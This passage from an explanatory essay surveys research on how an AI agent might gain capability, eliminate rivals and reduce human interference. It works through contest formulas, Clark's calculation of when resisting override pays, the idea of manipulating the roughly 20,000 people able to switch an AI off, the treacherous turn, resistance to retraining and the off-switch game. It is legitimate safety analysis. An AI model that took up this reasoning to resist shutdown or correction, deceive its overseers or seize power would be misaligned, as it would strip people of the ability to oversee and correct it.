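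As a third choice, Salib's system could wait until it can align a successor reliably. Waiting would usually be best for a system that was safe in the meantime, but Salib points out that developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. A system that expected its developers to replace it next year would have little to gain from waiting ten years for a reliable method. He suggests that AI systems in this position might agree among themselves not to build stronger ones, and might even obstruct human research. Even if that delayed superintelligence, people would face AI systems working against them.

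Solving the successor problem would not necessarily protect people either. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that every self-improving system would have reason to develop a theory of AI safety to control its successors, and that an unaligned system might find one first. It could then become more capable without risking its own goals, even if those goals were very bad for everyone else.

### Developers already raise AI capability on purpose

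Companies are already working to make AI more capable, so an AI system can gain capability without going rogue. They raise money, buy chips, train stronger models and use their current models to help with research. Salib acknowledges that people could push AI past human level this way regardless of what the AI systems preferred.

An AI system might also gain capability faster with human help than by rebelling. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a system that turned on its developers early would have to improve itself and escape their control at the same time, and each task would interfere with the other. It would also make enemies, and nobody would restart it if an attempted improvement went wrong. They expect a system that cooperates with its developers to have an advantage over one that has to fight them. This would give a system that sought dominance a further reason to cooperate while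 it was still weak.

But developers usually raise capability by training a new model, whose goals may differ from the old one's. AI systems as a group become more capable, but any particular system may be switched off before it benefits.

### Measurements of AI doing AI research in 2026

Several groups tried in 2026 to measure how far AI had begun to contribute to its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable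 answers.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's estimates of human times were off by about as much as completion times vary between people.

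Models did much worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for Bostrom's list because strategy depends on judgements that nobody can check quickly. A system might therefore become very good at improving AI software well before it became a good strategist.

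In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

METR also spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up. Estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on the method, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent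 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

In the growth example, one agent grows twice as fast as the other, which gives it a threefold lead in two years. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

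*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such extrapolations do not match what happens inside the companies. Naam used estimates based on METR's measure to find the length of task that models should complete 80 per cent of the time, then compared this with data on real work. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research tasks are messier than test problems, so the pace of research may not rise as fast as test results.

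Statements from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, differ on how much AI is speeding up its progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the laboratory credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

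Kavukcuoglu was using the term for AI that helps to build its successors, which is a much weaker condition than AI that improves itself without people. The two statements could both be true if research was becoming harder and help from AI was offsetting that. Progress would then be steady, but would be slower without AI. This would be the kind of feedback Bostrom describes, though not yet strong enough to let one developer keep widening its lead.

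## Removing rivals and other threats

An agent can improve its chances by weakening its opponents as well as by growing stronger. In their 2018 chapter on military AI, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that any system seeking control over the world would develop the means to defeat whoever could stop it. They call this militarisation, which includes any way of killing an opponent or changing its will without negotiation, together with the strategy needed to win. A system that disarmed a nuclear power without hurting anyone would also have militarised, because that state would see the disarmament as an act of war.

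### Why an agent would prepare to fight

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a goal covering at least the whole surface of the Earth will conflict with the goals of people, states or other AI systems, and that a system that loses the conflict will achieve little.

Turchin and Denkenberger think the same is true of a benevolent system. To protect everyone from dangerous AI, it would have to be able to act everywhere, including in countries whose governments objected. It would prefer not to harm people, but if its success were in doubt, it could calculate that a very good outcome justified sacrificing some lives. They point out that communists reasoned this way about millions of victims but never achieved their ideal society.

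In their view, even a system that does not try to maximise anything would have to choose between losing to rivals that had prepared for conflict and putting its other aims aside until it had won, much as civilians become soldiers in wartime.

This reasoning explains why the winner of a struggle for the world would probably be a system that had prepared for one, but it does not show that there will be a struggle or that most systems would join it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that control over resources might help a system reach its objective, but deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power. Turchin and Denkenberger set aside systems that do not seek domination, arguing that they would probably have little effect on world events. That is doubtful, since many such systems could together stop one that did seek domination.

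### The agent's opponents

Turchin and Denkenberger's five kinds of opponent would endanger the agent in different ways and at different times.

| Opponent | What it could do to the agent | When the danger arises |
|---|---|---|
| Owners and creators | Switch it off, or start a copy with different goals | From the beginning |
| Nation states | Use force against it or its developers | Once they see it as a threat |
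| Other AI teams | Build a system that can compete with it | When they come close to succeeding |
| Other AI systems | Defeat it, or make it share control | As soon as one exists |
| Hypothetical enemies, such as later AI systems or alien ones | Displace it after it has won | At any time in the future |

Turchin and Denkenberger think that stopping other AI teams would probably be more urgent than disarming states, because a rival AI system may be much harder to fight and may grow much faster. States are the most powerful actors today, but a state with a strength of 10 will probably still be at about 10 in four months, while a rival system that starts at 1 and doubles every month will have reached 16. If another team learned that the first system had begun improving itself, it might also rush its own system into self-improvement before that system was ready.

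The two authors do not expect states to be easy opponents either. States are adopting AI themselves, so a new system may have only a small lead over them, which could make the conflict more violent. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger describe a "young AI" stage, when a system is only slightly more capable than people and has to fight for its survival. They expect the danger of catastrophe to peak between the first self-improving system and the moment when one system, or a group of them, gains global power.

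Yudkowsky and Soares consider a much stronger system, which people would have little hope of resisting. A Lawfare review of their book calls its central thesis unproven, partly because nobody has settled whether a misaligned AI system would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

### How soon a second system would follow

The case for acting quickly against other teams depends on how close behind they are. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate a gap of about eight hours by dividing the 8,760 hours in a year among 1,000 teams, which gives 8.8 hours. This is the average gap, though they call it the median, which would be about six hours.

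The estimate assumes that all 1,000 teams succeed within the same year and that no team's progress affects another's. Most teams work on narrow AI, so the number of serious competitors is probably far smaller. With ten teams, the average gap between the first success and the second would be about 33 days, which might give a fast-growing system time to secure its lead. The assumption that teams progress independently could also be wrong. Teams that copy one another would finish closer together, while a team with far more computing power could finish long before the rest.

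Rivals sometimes reach the same invention at almost the same time. Turchin and Denkenberger mention Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who filed for patents on the telephone within hours of each other in 1876. A long legal fight over patents followed.

### Growing stronger or weakening an opponent

A formula from the economics of conflict helps to compare capability gain with threat removal. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, attributes it to the economist Gordon Tullock. If the agent has strength *x* and its opponent has strength *y*, then

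chance of winning = *x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*)

The number *m* sets how decisive an advantage in strength is. When *m* is small, the weaker side often wins. As *m* grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win. The strengths below are invented for illustration.

| *m* | Chance with strength 1 against 10 | After doubling *x* or halving *y* | Chance with strength 10 against 10 | After doubling *x* or halving *y* |
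|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 31% | 50% | 59% |
| 1 | 9% | 17% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% | 50% | 80% |

Doubling the agent's strength has the same effect as halving its opponent's, because only the ratio of their strengths matters. The agent's choice between the two therefore depends on the resources each would take and what could go wrong.

Suppose destroying a unit of strength takes as many resources as building one. An agent with 1 unit facing an opponent with 10 can double its own strength by building one unit, but would have to destroy five to halve its opponent's. If the agent has 10 units and the opponent has 1, it would have to build ten to double its own strength, but destroy only half a unit to halve its opponent's. Under this assumption, a weaker agent does better to grow, and a stronger one does better to weaken its opponent. In Bostrom's account of a takeover, the AI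 also builds its strength first and uses force last.

A failed attack can also do the agent more harm than a failed attempt to grow. Suppose that *m* is 1 and the weak agent's attack has an 80 per cent chance of halving its opponent's strength, but failure would leave it no chance of winning. Its overall chance of winning is then 0.8 × 17, or about 13 per cent, compared with 17 per cent if it doubled its own strength. If the attack had more than a 45 per cent chance of failing, the agent would be more likely to win if it did nothing.

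The value of *m* also determines who gains from a fight in which the winner takes everything both sides had. When *m* is exactly 1, an agent with one unit fighting an opponent with ten has a one in eleven chance of ending up with all eleven, so on average it ends up with the one unit it started with. The stronger side gains on average when *m* is above 1, and the weaker side gains on average when *m* is below 1. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls these contests "rich-rewarding" and "poor-rewarding" respectively. Any damage from the fighting makes the contest worse for both sides.

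### Contests with many rivals

With several contestants, each one's chance is its own *x*^*m* divided by the total for all of them. Removing a threat is therefore less attractive when there are many rivals. An agent that is one of eleven equals has a 9 per cent chance of winning. If it eliminates one rival, its chance rises to 10 per cent, but so does that of each of the nine remaining rivals, without any effort or risk on their part. An agent that is one of three equals raises its chance from 33 to 50 per cent by eliminating a rival. For this reason, Konrad (2000) concludes in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, a study of lobbying, that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon.

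Being ahead also makes an agent a target. According to *Sabotage in contests*, a survey of the economic literature, most saboteurs aim at the most able contestant. *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (2005) models contests with several rounds, in which a contestant can harm a rival it might face only in a later round. With some mixes of ability, only the most able contestant does this, and with others nobody does.

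An attack might also lead separate rivals to unite. Suppose that *m* is 2 and that the agent faces ten rivals, each as strong as itself. If they compete separately, the agent's chance of winning is 9 per cent. If they combine into one opponent ten times as strong as the agent, its chance falls to 1 per cent. The agent therefore has a strong reason not to frighten them into an alliance.

### Preventing new rivals after a takeover

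The agent would still need to remove threats after it had defeated everyone. Suppose that a newcomer appears in one year out of ten, and that the ruling agent is 100 times as strong as any newcomer. With *m* at 1, each newcomer has about a 1 per cent chance of winning, so the agent's risk of losing control is about 0.1 per cent a year. It would have about a 37 per cent chance of still being in control after 1,000 years. If it made newcomers half as common, or doubled its lead over them, that chance would rise to about 61 per cent.

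To have a good chance of staying in control indefinitely, the agent would have to keep reducing its yearly risk of losing control. If that risk started at 0.1 per cent and halved every century, the agent's chance of never losing control would be about 82 per cent.

Some of the new rivals could be the agent's own successors, as Salib warns. Turchin and Denkenberger describe two ways a system could improve its own software. It could change its code while running, which might make it crash, or it could change a copy and test that. The copy might turn out to be more intelligent than the original and refuse to let the original shut it down after a failed test. Changing its running code would avoid creating a second system, but the changes would have to leave the core alone, so they would give the system less of an advantage over its competitors. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore expect a system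 in a contest to work on copies, despite the risk of creating another rival.

Expansion into space could also create rivals. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a distant outpost would need an AI system able to act without waiting for orders. Over time such a system might change and return as an enemy. The original system would therefore need defences against its own outposts.

Turchin and Denkenberger worry that the agent might never disarm, because there would always be another possible enemy to prepare for. They compare it to the Soviet Union, which spent enormous sums on its military instead of on the workers it was supposed to serve. They hope that an AI system would be rational enough to strike a balance.

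The contest formula suggests that it could. Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources, faces a possible rival with a strength of 1, and will lose everything if the rival wins. It cannot use the units it spends on defence for its final goal. With *m* at 1, it does best by spending about 9 units, which gives it a 90 per cent chance of keeping the other 91. Against a rival with a strength of 10, it would spend about 23. An agent that values resources in proportion to their amount would therefore always keep some defences, but would not spend everything on them.

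### Dependence on the people it would harm

An AI system runs on hardware that people make, power and repair. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, points out that a system that killed all humans before it could run its whole supply chain would risk destroying itself. Until the system had replaced the people it relied on, removing them would weaken it rather than help it gain lasting power.

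The attack might also go wrong in ways the system did not foresee. Turchin and Denkenberger quote the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's warning that war is always more difficult than expected. They think a superintelligence with much weaker opponents could work out its losses in advance, but a young system short of time could make mistakes. If it stopped working during a conflict, it would lose control of whatever it had started.

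An attack that left survivors might not remove the threat. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even an unprecedented disaster does not necessarily mean that nobody survives or recovers. If the survivors could eventually build another AI system, the agent would have made enemies and could still face a rival. It could instead try to end people's ability to build advanced AI while leaving them alive, but it would then have to keep watching them.

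States might also attack first. Patell and Guest warn that if one country seemed likely to gain powerful AI well before the others, its adversaries could be tempted to start a preventive conflict. Turchin and Denkenberger think the weaker side would have the most reason to strike, since it would expect to lose everything if it waited. If an agent openly sought dominance, every state would have this reason to attack it.

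### Deterrence between AI systems

Two AI systems that could seriously harm each other might decide not to fight. Turchin and Denkenberger think that if both were benevolent and had identical goals, one could switch itself off to avoid a conflict. If their goals differed only in details, they could merge. But either system might suspect the other of lying about its goals. Researchers have proposed that AI systems could show each other their source code as proof, and Turchin and Denkenberger reply that a system could fake the code.

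Without trust, they expect something like the Cold War, in which both sides keep a truce while preparing for it to end. They call this "semi-stable". Fear of mutual destruction would discourage an attack, but the real Cold War had many near misses, and each side would keep hoping to win eventually.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses deterrence between states trying to stop one another from pulling ahead in AI. It warns that there is always a chance someone will misunderstand a threat, so that a threat meant to prevent a conflict starts one. It adds that a race without deterrence could also escalate, and that deterrence could give researchers more time to make AI safe. However, AI systems that must prevail over a powerful adversary have particularly strong incentives to seek power, and their designers have reason to encourage this.

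Whether peace can last also depends on what a surprise attack would gain. Hirshleifer points out that under the formula above, peace is never stable. If neither side spends anything on fighting, the smallest effort by one of them raises its chance of winning from 50 to 100 per cent. He proposes an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*y* − *x*)))

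Here *x* and *y* are the amounts the two sides spend, and *k* sets how much the difference between them matters. Suppose that *k* is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100. Two sides that spend nothing can each expect 50. A side that spends 10 while the other spends nothing raises its chance of winning to about 60 per cent, but after paying the 10 it can expect slightly less than 50, so neither side gains by arming. Hirshleifer thinks this version suits conflicts in which the losers have places to hide, information is poor and the victor grows tired.

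Peace in this version still depends on how much the prize is worth. With *k* at 0.04, each side has reason to arm once that value exceeds 100. For an agent with an open-ended goal, the prize might be the whole future, so an arrangement that kept two states at peace might not restrain two such agents.

One side may also give in without a fight. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66. The second spends nothing, because it can expect to keep about 7 per cent of the prize even in defeat. If surrender left it with nothing, it would have more reason to resist. An agent could therefore face a harder fight if its opponents expected it to destroy them than if they expected it to spare them.

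### Why agreements might fail

Fighting uses up resources that the two sides could have divided, so some agreement is usually better for both than war. Suppose a prize is worth 100, the agent has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The agent can then expect 50 from war, and its opponent 30. Both would do better with any split that gave the agent between 50 and 70.

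Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses this bargaining model to argue that two causes of war are especially likely between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities. One is poor information. People find it hard to measure what an AI system can do or to understand how it works, and the two sides may analyse the same facts differently. If the agent in the example believed its chance of winning was 90 per cent, it would demand at least 80. Its opponent, still believing the chance was 60 per cent, would concede no more than 70, so the two could not reach an agreement.

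The other cause is that one side may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose both sides know that the agent's chance of winning will rise from 60 to 90 per cent by next year. The agent could then demand at least 80, leaving its opponent with 20 or less. The opponent can expect 30 from fighting now, so it may attack even if the agent promises never to reopen the agreement. Fast growth in an agent's capability makes this problem worse.

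AI systems may be able to make promises in ways that people can't. Researchers have studied computer agents that can inspect each other and commit to cooperating only if the other does the same, which can solve problems in which each side would otherwise betray the other. Most of this research assumed that the agents had no secrets. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, extends it to agents with private information, which they can agree to reveal on certain conditions.

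Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk want AI systems to adopt safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two systems might agree to accept the predicted result of a war instead of fighting it. The stronger side would still get the better terms, but neither side would suffer the damage of fighting. The researchers warn that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might first make commitments that rule out such agreements.

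Commercial AI models do not yet seem inclined to de-escalate conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both players announced an intended action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. When both sides found each other's threats credible, the conflict sped up. The models never used any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

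GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. It won six of those eight games, but lost all four of its games without a deadline, in which it was usually restrained. This bears on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that the prospect of a competitor would give a superintelligence a deadline. However, Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines, which may account for part of the change. The models were also playing national leaders in a game with winners and losers, so their behavior is weak evidence about how they would treat rivals to their own goals.

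### Turchin and Denkenberger's peaceful alternatives

Turchin and Denkenberger do not want anyone to build a military AI system to win this contest. They end their chapter with four ways people might avoid it.

One proposal is to create thousands or millions of AI systems, so many that none might have an advantage over the rest. But elsewhere in the chapter the authors suggest that smaller systems would tend to join one of the two largest, as voters and politicians do in two-party countries. The result would be a standoff between two blocs.

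Another proposal is to build systems that keep their goals fixed or never create new subgoals, so that they would not develop a goal of removing rivals. Turchin and Denkenberger admit that this would protect people only from the systems built that way, and that systems without this restriction might gain an advantage.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed an "AI nanny", a limited superintelligence under international control that would not improve itself. It would stop anyone from creating dangerous AI systems and help solve humanity's other problems. The nanny would still have to prevent rivals from appearing, so its safety would depend on whether the countries involved could keep control of it and agree on its orders.

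The remaining alternative is a global ban on creating such AI. Critics often object that each country would have reason to cheat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines this objection with a model of two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both states.

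The outcome depends largely on how bad the states think that catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning. If they fear it little and are almost level, both race. If they fear it enough, pausing is the best choice for each, whatever the other does. In between, both sometimes prefer pausing together to racing, but each needs to trust the other to pause. In other cases, the leader pauses and the state behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake.

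## Reducing interference from people

People can interfere with an AI system without being hostile to it. An operator might switch it off to save money, correct something it does not regard as a mistake, or retrain it because customers want something different. Any of these could keep the system from reaching almost any goal it might have, so it has some reason to make them less likely.

### What a small risk of interruption costs

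Suppose a plan fails if anyone stops the agent before the plan is complete. If the risk of being stopped is 1 per cent a month, a 100-month plan has about a 37 per cent chance of success. Cutting the risk to 0.1 per cent a month raises that chance to about 90 per cent, but makes almost no difference to a one-month plan.

| Length of plan | Chance of finishing at 1% a month | Chance of finishing at 0.1% a month | How many times as likely at the lower risk |
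|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 99% | 99.9% | 1.01 |
| 12 months | 89% | 99% | 1.1 |
| 100 months | 37% | 90% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 months | 0.004% | 37% | About 8,500 |

Interference does the most harm to a plan that achieves nothing until its last day. It would do less if the agent made steady progress over the 100 months and kept whatever it had achieved when somebody stopped it. The agent could then expect to complete about 63 months of work at the higher risk and 95 at the lower one.

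### Staying in operation, keeping goals and needing people less

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines how easy that would be. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, summarizes Omohundro's argument about self-preservation as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

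Developers also want agents that do not give up, because an agent that stops at the first setback is useless for a long project. Chin (2026) points out in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that the same persistence becomes resistance if the agent treats a shutdown order as one more obstacle.

Retraining can be worse for an agent's goal than a shutdown, because a retrained system may work against its old goal with all the skills and resources it had before, rather than just stop pursuing it. *Institutional AI* (2026) applies this to systems still in training. If a system's goal extends beyond its next parameter update, the system may have reason to avoid changes that would replace that goal.

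In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rational agents must preserve their goals. An agent that drops a goal becomes worse at achieving it, but by then it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. This is a good objection to the claim that rationality alone requires an agent to guard its goals. It is weaker when applied to an agent like Omohundro's chess robot, which would decide whether to allow retraining while it still cared about chess.

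Even without an off switch, people could stop an agent that needed them for electricity, repairs or permission. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want its own infrastructure, built to keep working through a pandemic or a nuclear explosion. But replacing everything people provide would take resources the agent could otherwise use to pursue its goal.

### Human override as a cost

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) tries to state exactly when people's power to override an agent hinders it, whatever its goal. Clark divides this power into capacity and propensity. Capacity is whether people could carry out an override, for example because an off switch exists and they can reach it. Propensity is how likely they are to do so. Clark's main claim is that an agent can expect to achieve less as propensity rises, if capacity, the resources people supply and the damage that interventions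 do stay the same.

If *X* is what the agent could expect to achieve with no interventions, *v* is the probability of an intervention and *L* is the loss it would cause, then

expected achievement = *X* − *vL*

If *X* is 100, *v* is 20 per cent and *L* is 50, the agent can expect to achieve 90. If *v* falls to 10 per cent, it can expect 95. The calculation is the same whether the agent is making paperclips or proving theorems.

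Clark makes several assumptions:

- The agent has to keep running for some time, with its objective unchanged, to reach its goal.
- The goal does not by definition require people to exist and do well. Many goals that mention people still meet this condition. A world with no people in it contains no human suffering, for example, so it would satisfy a goal of minimising suffering.
- The agent is "settled", which means that it sees no value in correction. It does not treat an override as evidence about its goal, or expect overseers to catch its mistakes.
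- The agent's preferences are consistent enough for expected utility to represent them.

Clark concedes that the claim is "nearly analytic", or close to true by definition, once these conditions are attached, so most of the dispute is about whether real systems would meet them. An agent could be certain of its goal and still value oversight because it knows that it makes mistakes. If interventions reduced its success by 10 units on average but prevented errors that would have reduced it by 15, the agent would be better off with them. Clark conjectures that training usually produces settled agents, but admits that present evidence runs against this.

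Clark also tested whether AI models could work out the argument for themselves. Eight models from different companies received the premises without the paper's vocabulary and gave 79 answers, all scored by a single AI model. In 76 answers, the model concluded that possible intervention lowers what the agent can expect to achieve. In 60, it concluded that the agent has reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. In an earlier trial, three of the eight models rejected that second step because the premises described the override as outside the agent's control. After Clark separated capacity from propensity, no model rejected it on those grounds. Current models can evidently work out this reasoning, but that isn't evidence that they would act on it.

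An agent whose goal depends on human welfare has no reason to get rid of humanity. Clark argues that it could still have reason to weaken people's control, because few people can switch it off compared with the number whose welfare counts. Clark estimates that the leading AI laboratories and their regulators employ roughly 20,000 people, out of a world population of 8.1 billion. If the agent added up everyone's welfare, manipulating those 20,000 could reduce the total by at most about 0.00025 per cent, and a tiny benefit to everyone else would outweigh that. The argument fails if the goal forbids manipulation outright, or if it counts the loss of human control as a harm to everybody.

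### How resistance can backfire

An agent may have a reason to reduce interference but no good way to do it. An attempt could fail, and people who noticed it might intervene when they otherwise would have left the agent alone. Clark compares making an attempt with simply accepting the risk:

net gain = *qg* − *c* − *p*(*D* − *vL*)

Here *q* is the chance that the attempt works, *g* is what the agent would gain if it did, and *c* is what the agent gives up to make the attempt. *p* is the chance that the attempt provokes an intervention, and *D* is the loss that intervention would cause.

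In the example above, *vL* is 10. Suppose an attempt uses up 1 unit and has a 60 per cent chance of halving the risk of intervention, which would gain the agent 5 units. If the attempt provoked people, the agent would lose 60 units, 50 more than *vL*. With a 10 per cent chance of provoking them, the net gain is 3 − 1 − 5 = −3, so the agent does better by accepting the risk of intervention. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of provoking people is below 4 per cent.

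An agent that people already trust has even less to gain. If the chance of an intervention were 1 per cent instead of 20, halving it would gain the agent only a quarter of a unit, which is less than it would lose by making the attempt.

Removing people altogether would also remove what they supply. If human help were worth 30 units to the agent, removing people would gain it 10 units and lose it 30, even if the removal used no resources and was certain to succeed. This protects people less as an agent becomes better able to supply itself. Clark warns that the calculation covers only a single decision, so an agent that has no reason to resist today might have one later, when it depends less on people.

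### From self-preservation to conflict

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that self-preservation could lead to open conflict with people as AI systems grow stronger. A system might acquire survival as a subgoal, as Omohundro described. People might also give it that goal on purpose, because they want AI to replace humanity or because they want to interact with something that seems more human.

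An AI system that strongly aimed for dominance would try to keep people from turning it off. Its chances of success could improve if it no longer depended on them, and improve further if it then made them unable to disable it. In the extreme case, eliminating people would guarantee that they could never threaten it again. While the system was weaker than people, it would have reason to appear cooperative, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. If it learned that a new version was about to replace it, it might act even with a poor chance of success, since waiting could leave it with none.

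Bengio and his co-authors accept that people could strike a deal with a useful AI system that was too weak to defeat them. They expect the deal to last only until the system became strong enough to take over, because agreements between people tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict. They compare AI systems to an invasive species, because companies are designing these systems to do what people do now. A native species that competes with a much stronger one for the same niche usually ends up with a smaller niche, if it survives. They think this comparison is closer than that of predator and prey, a relationship that survives a large difference in power because the predator needs its prey.

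Each step towards eliminating people adds less to an agent's safety than the one before. If the monthly risk of interruption is already 0.1 per cent, cutting it to 0.01 per cent raises a 100-month plan's chance of success from 90 to 99 per cent, and removing the risk altogether adds only the last 1 per cent. An agent that wanted to survive only to finish the plan would have to weigh that last gain against the danger of a fight. Bengio and colleagues' extreme case is more plausible for an agent that wants to survive for ever, so giving an AI system survival as a final goal would be especially dangerous.

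### The off-switch game

The settled agent described by Clark and the self-preserving agent described by Bengio and colleagues both treat a shutdown as a loss, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an agent that would not. In their game, a robot and a human receive the same payoff, and the robot moves first. The robot wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human, *U*, could be positive or negative.

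| Robot's choice | Payoff if the human would let it act | Payoff if the human would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the action and wait | *U* | 0 |
| Act without asking | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot assigns a 60 per cent chance to the action being worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance to it being worth −10. Acting without asking has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows what she wants will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Waiting and leaving the off switch alone is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 more than acting without asking.

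The robot gains by waiting even when it is almost sure that the action is good. At 99 per cent confidence, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never does worse by waiting for a perfectly rational human, and that it does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Waiting helps because the human's decision gives the robot information about what she wants.

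This works only because the human has a reason for pressing the switch. Lightning might also shut the robot down, but it would be just as likely to strike when the action was good, so the robot would learn nothing from it and would have good reason to protect itself.

### When the robot would not defer

Real people make mistakes, so suppose the human makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, and that a good plan gains 10 points and a bad one loses 10. A robot that is 60 per cent sure of its plan should still wait, because it can expect 5 points if it waits and 2 if it acts. A robot that is 95 per cent sure acts, because it can expect 9 points if it does and 8.5 if it waits. When a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot has reason to wait only if it is at least as likely to be wrong as the human is. People would sometimes want a robot to act without waiting. Hadfield-Menell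 and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red off switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) works out what the robot would do for any pattern of beliefs and human errors. Designers could make the robot less sure of itself so that it defers more often, but a robot that is too unsure is not much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

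The robot may also know things that the human does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a woman wants an AI system to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system her computer has, and the AI system knows which version its code will work on. If the system always asks before running the code, the expected payoff is 1. The payoff rises to 1.75 if the system asks only about code for the newer version, which could crash the computer, and runs code for the older version without asking, since a mistake there would do little harm. In some cases, giving the human more information makes the system ask less often.

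The system in this example bypasses its user because doing so is better for her unless the system is wrong about what she wants. If it is wrong, she has lost her chance to correct it.

Asking must also take little or no time or trouble. The robot that is 99 per cent sure gains only 0.1 by waiting, so it would stop asking if the time or trouble of each question outweighed that gain. If it had another way to learn what the human wants, it might disable the switch, find out and then decide for itself. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI agent might not value learning at all, or might doubt that the human's decision would reveal her real preferences.

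Above all, the robot has to want what the human wants. A system that only wants to calculate digits of pi learns nothing about its goal when someone tries to switch it off. Clark points out that knowing where its goal came from would not change this, since the system could understand that its designers intended something else and still have no reason to care. Even a robot that did care about people's wishes might accept a shutdown but resist retraining that would make it stop caring.

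Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks a shutdown request could also sway agents quite unlike this robot. An agent may have many goals, some of which may involve people's welfare or wishes, and surviving could help with one goal and harm the rest. A request to shut down is also evidence that something is wrong. Suppose an agent sees a 1 per cent chance that its plan will end in disaster. If people would ask it to stop in 90 per cent of the cases that lead to disaster and 2 per cent of the others, a request should raise its estimate to about 31 per cent. An agent that cared at all about avoiding the disaster would then have a strong reason to stop.

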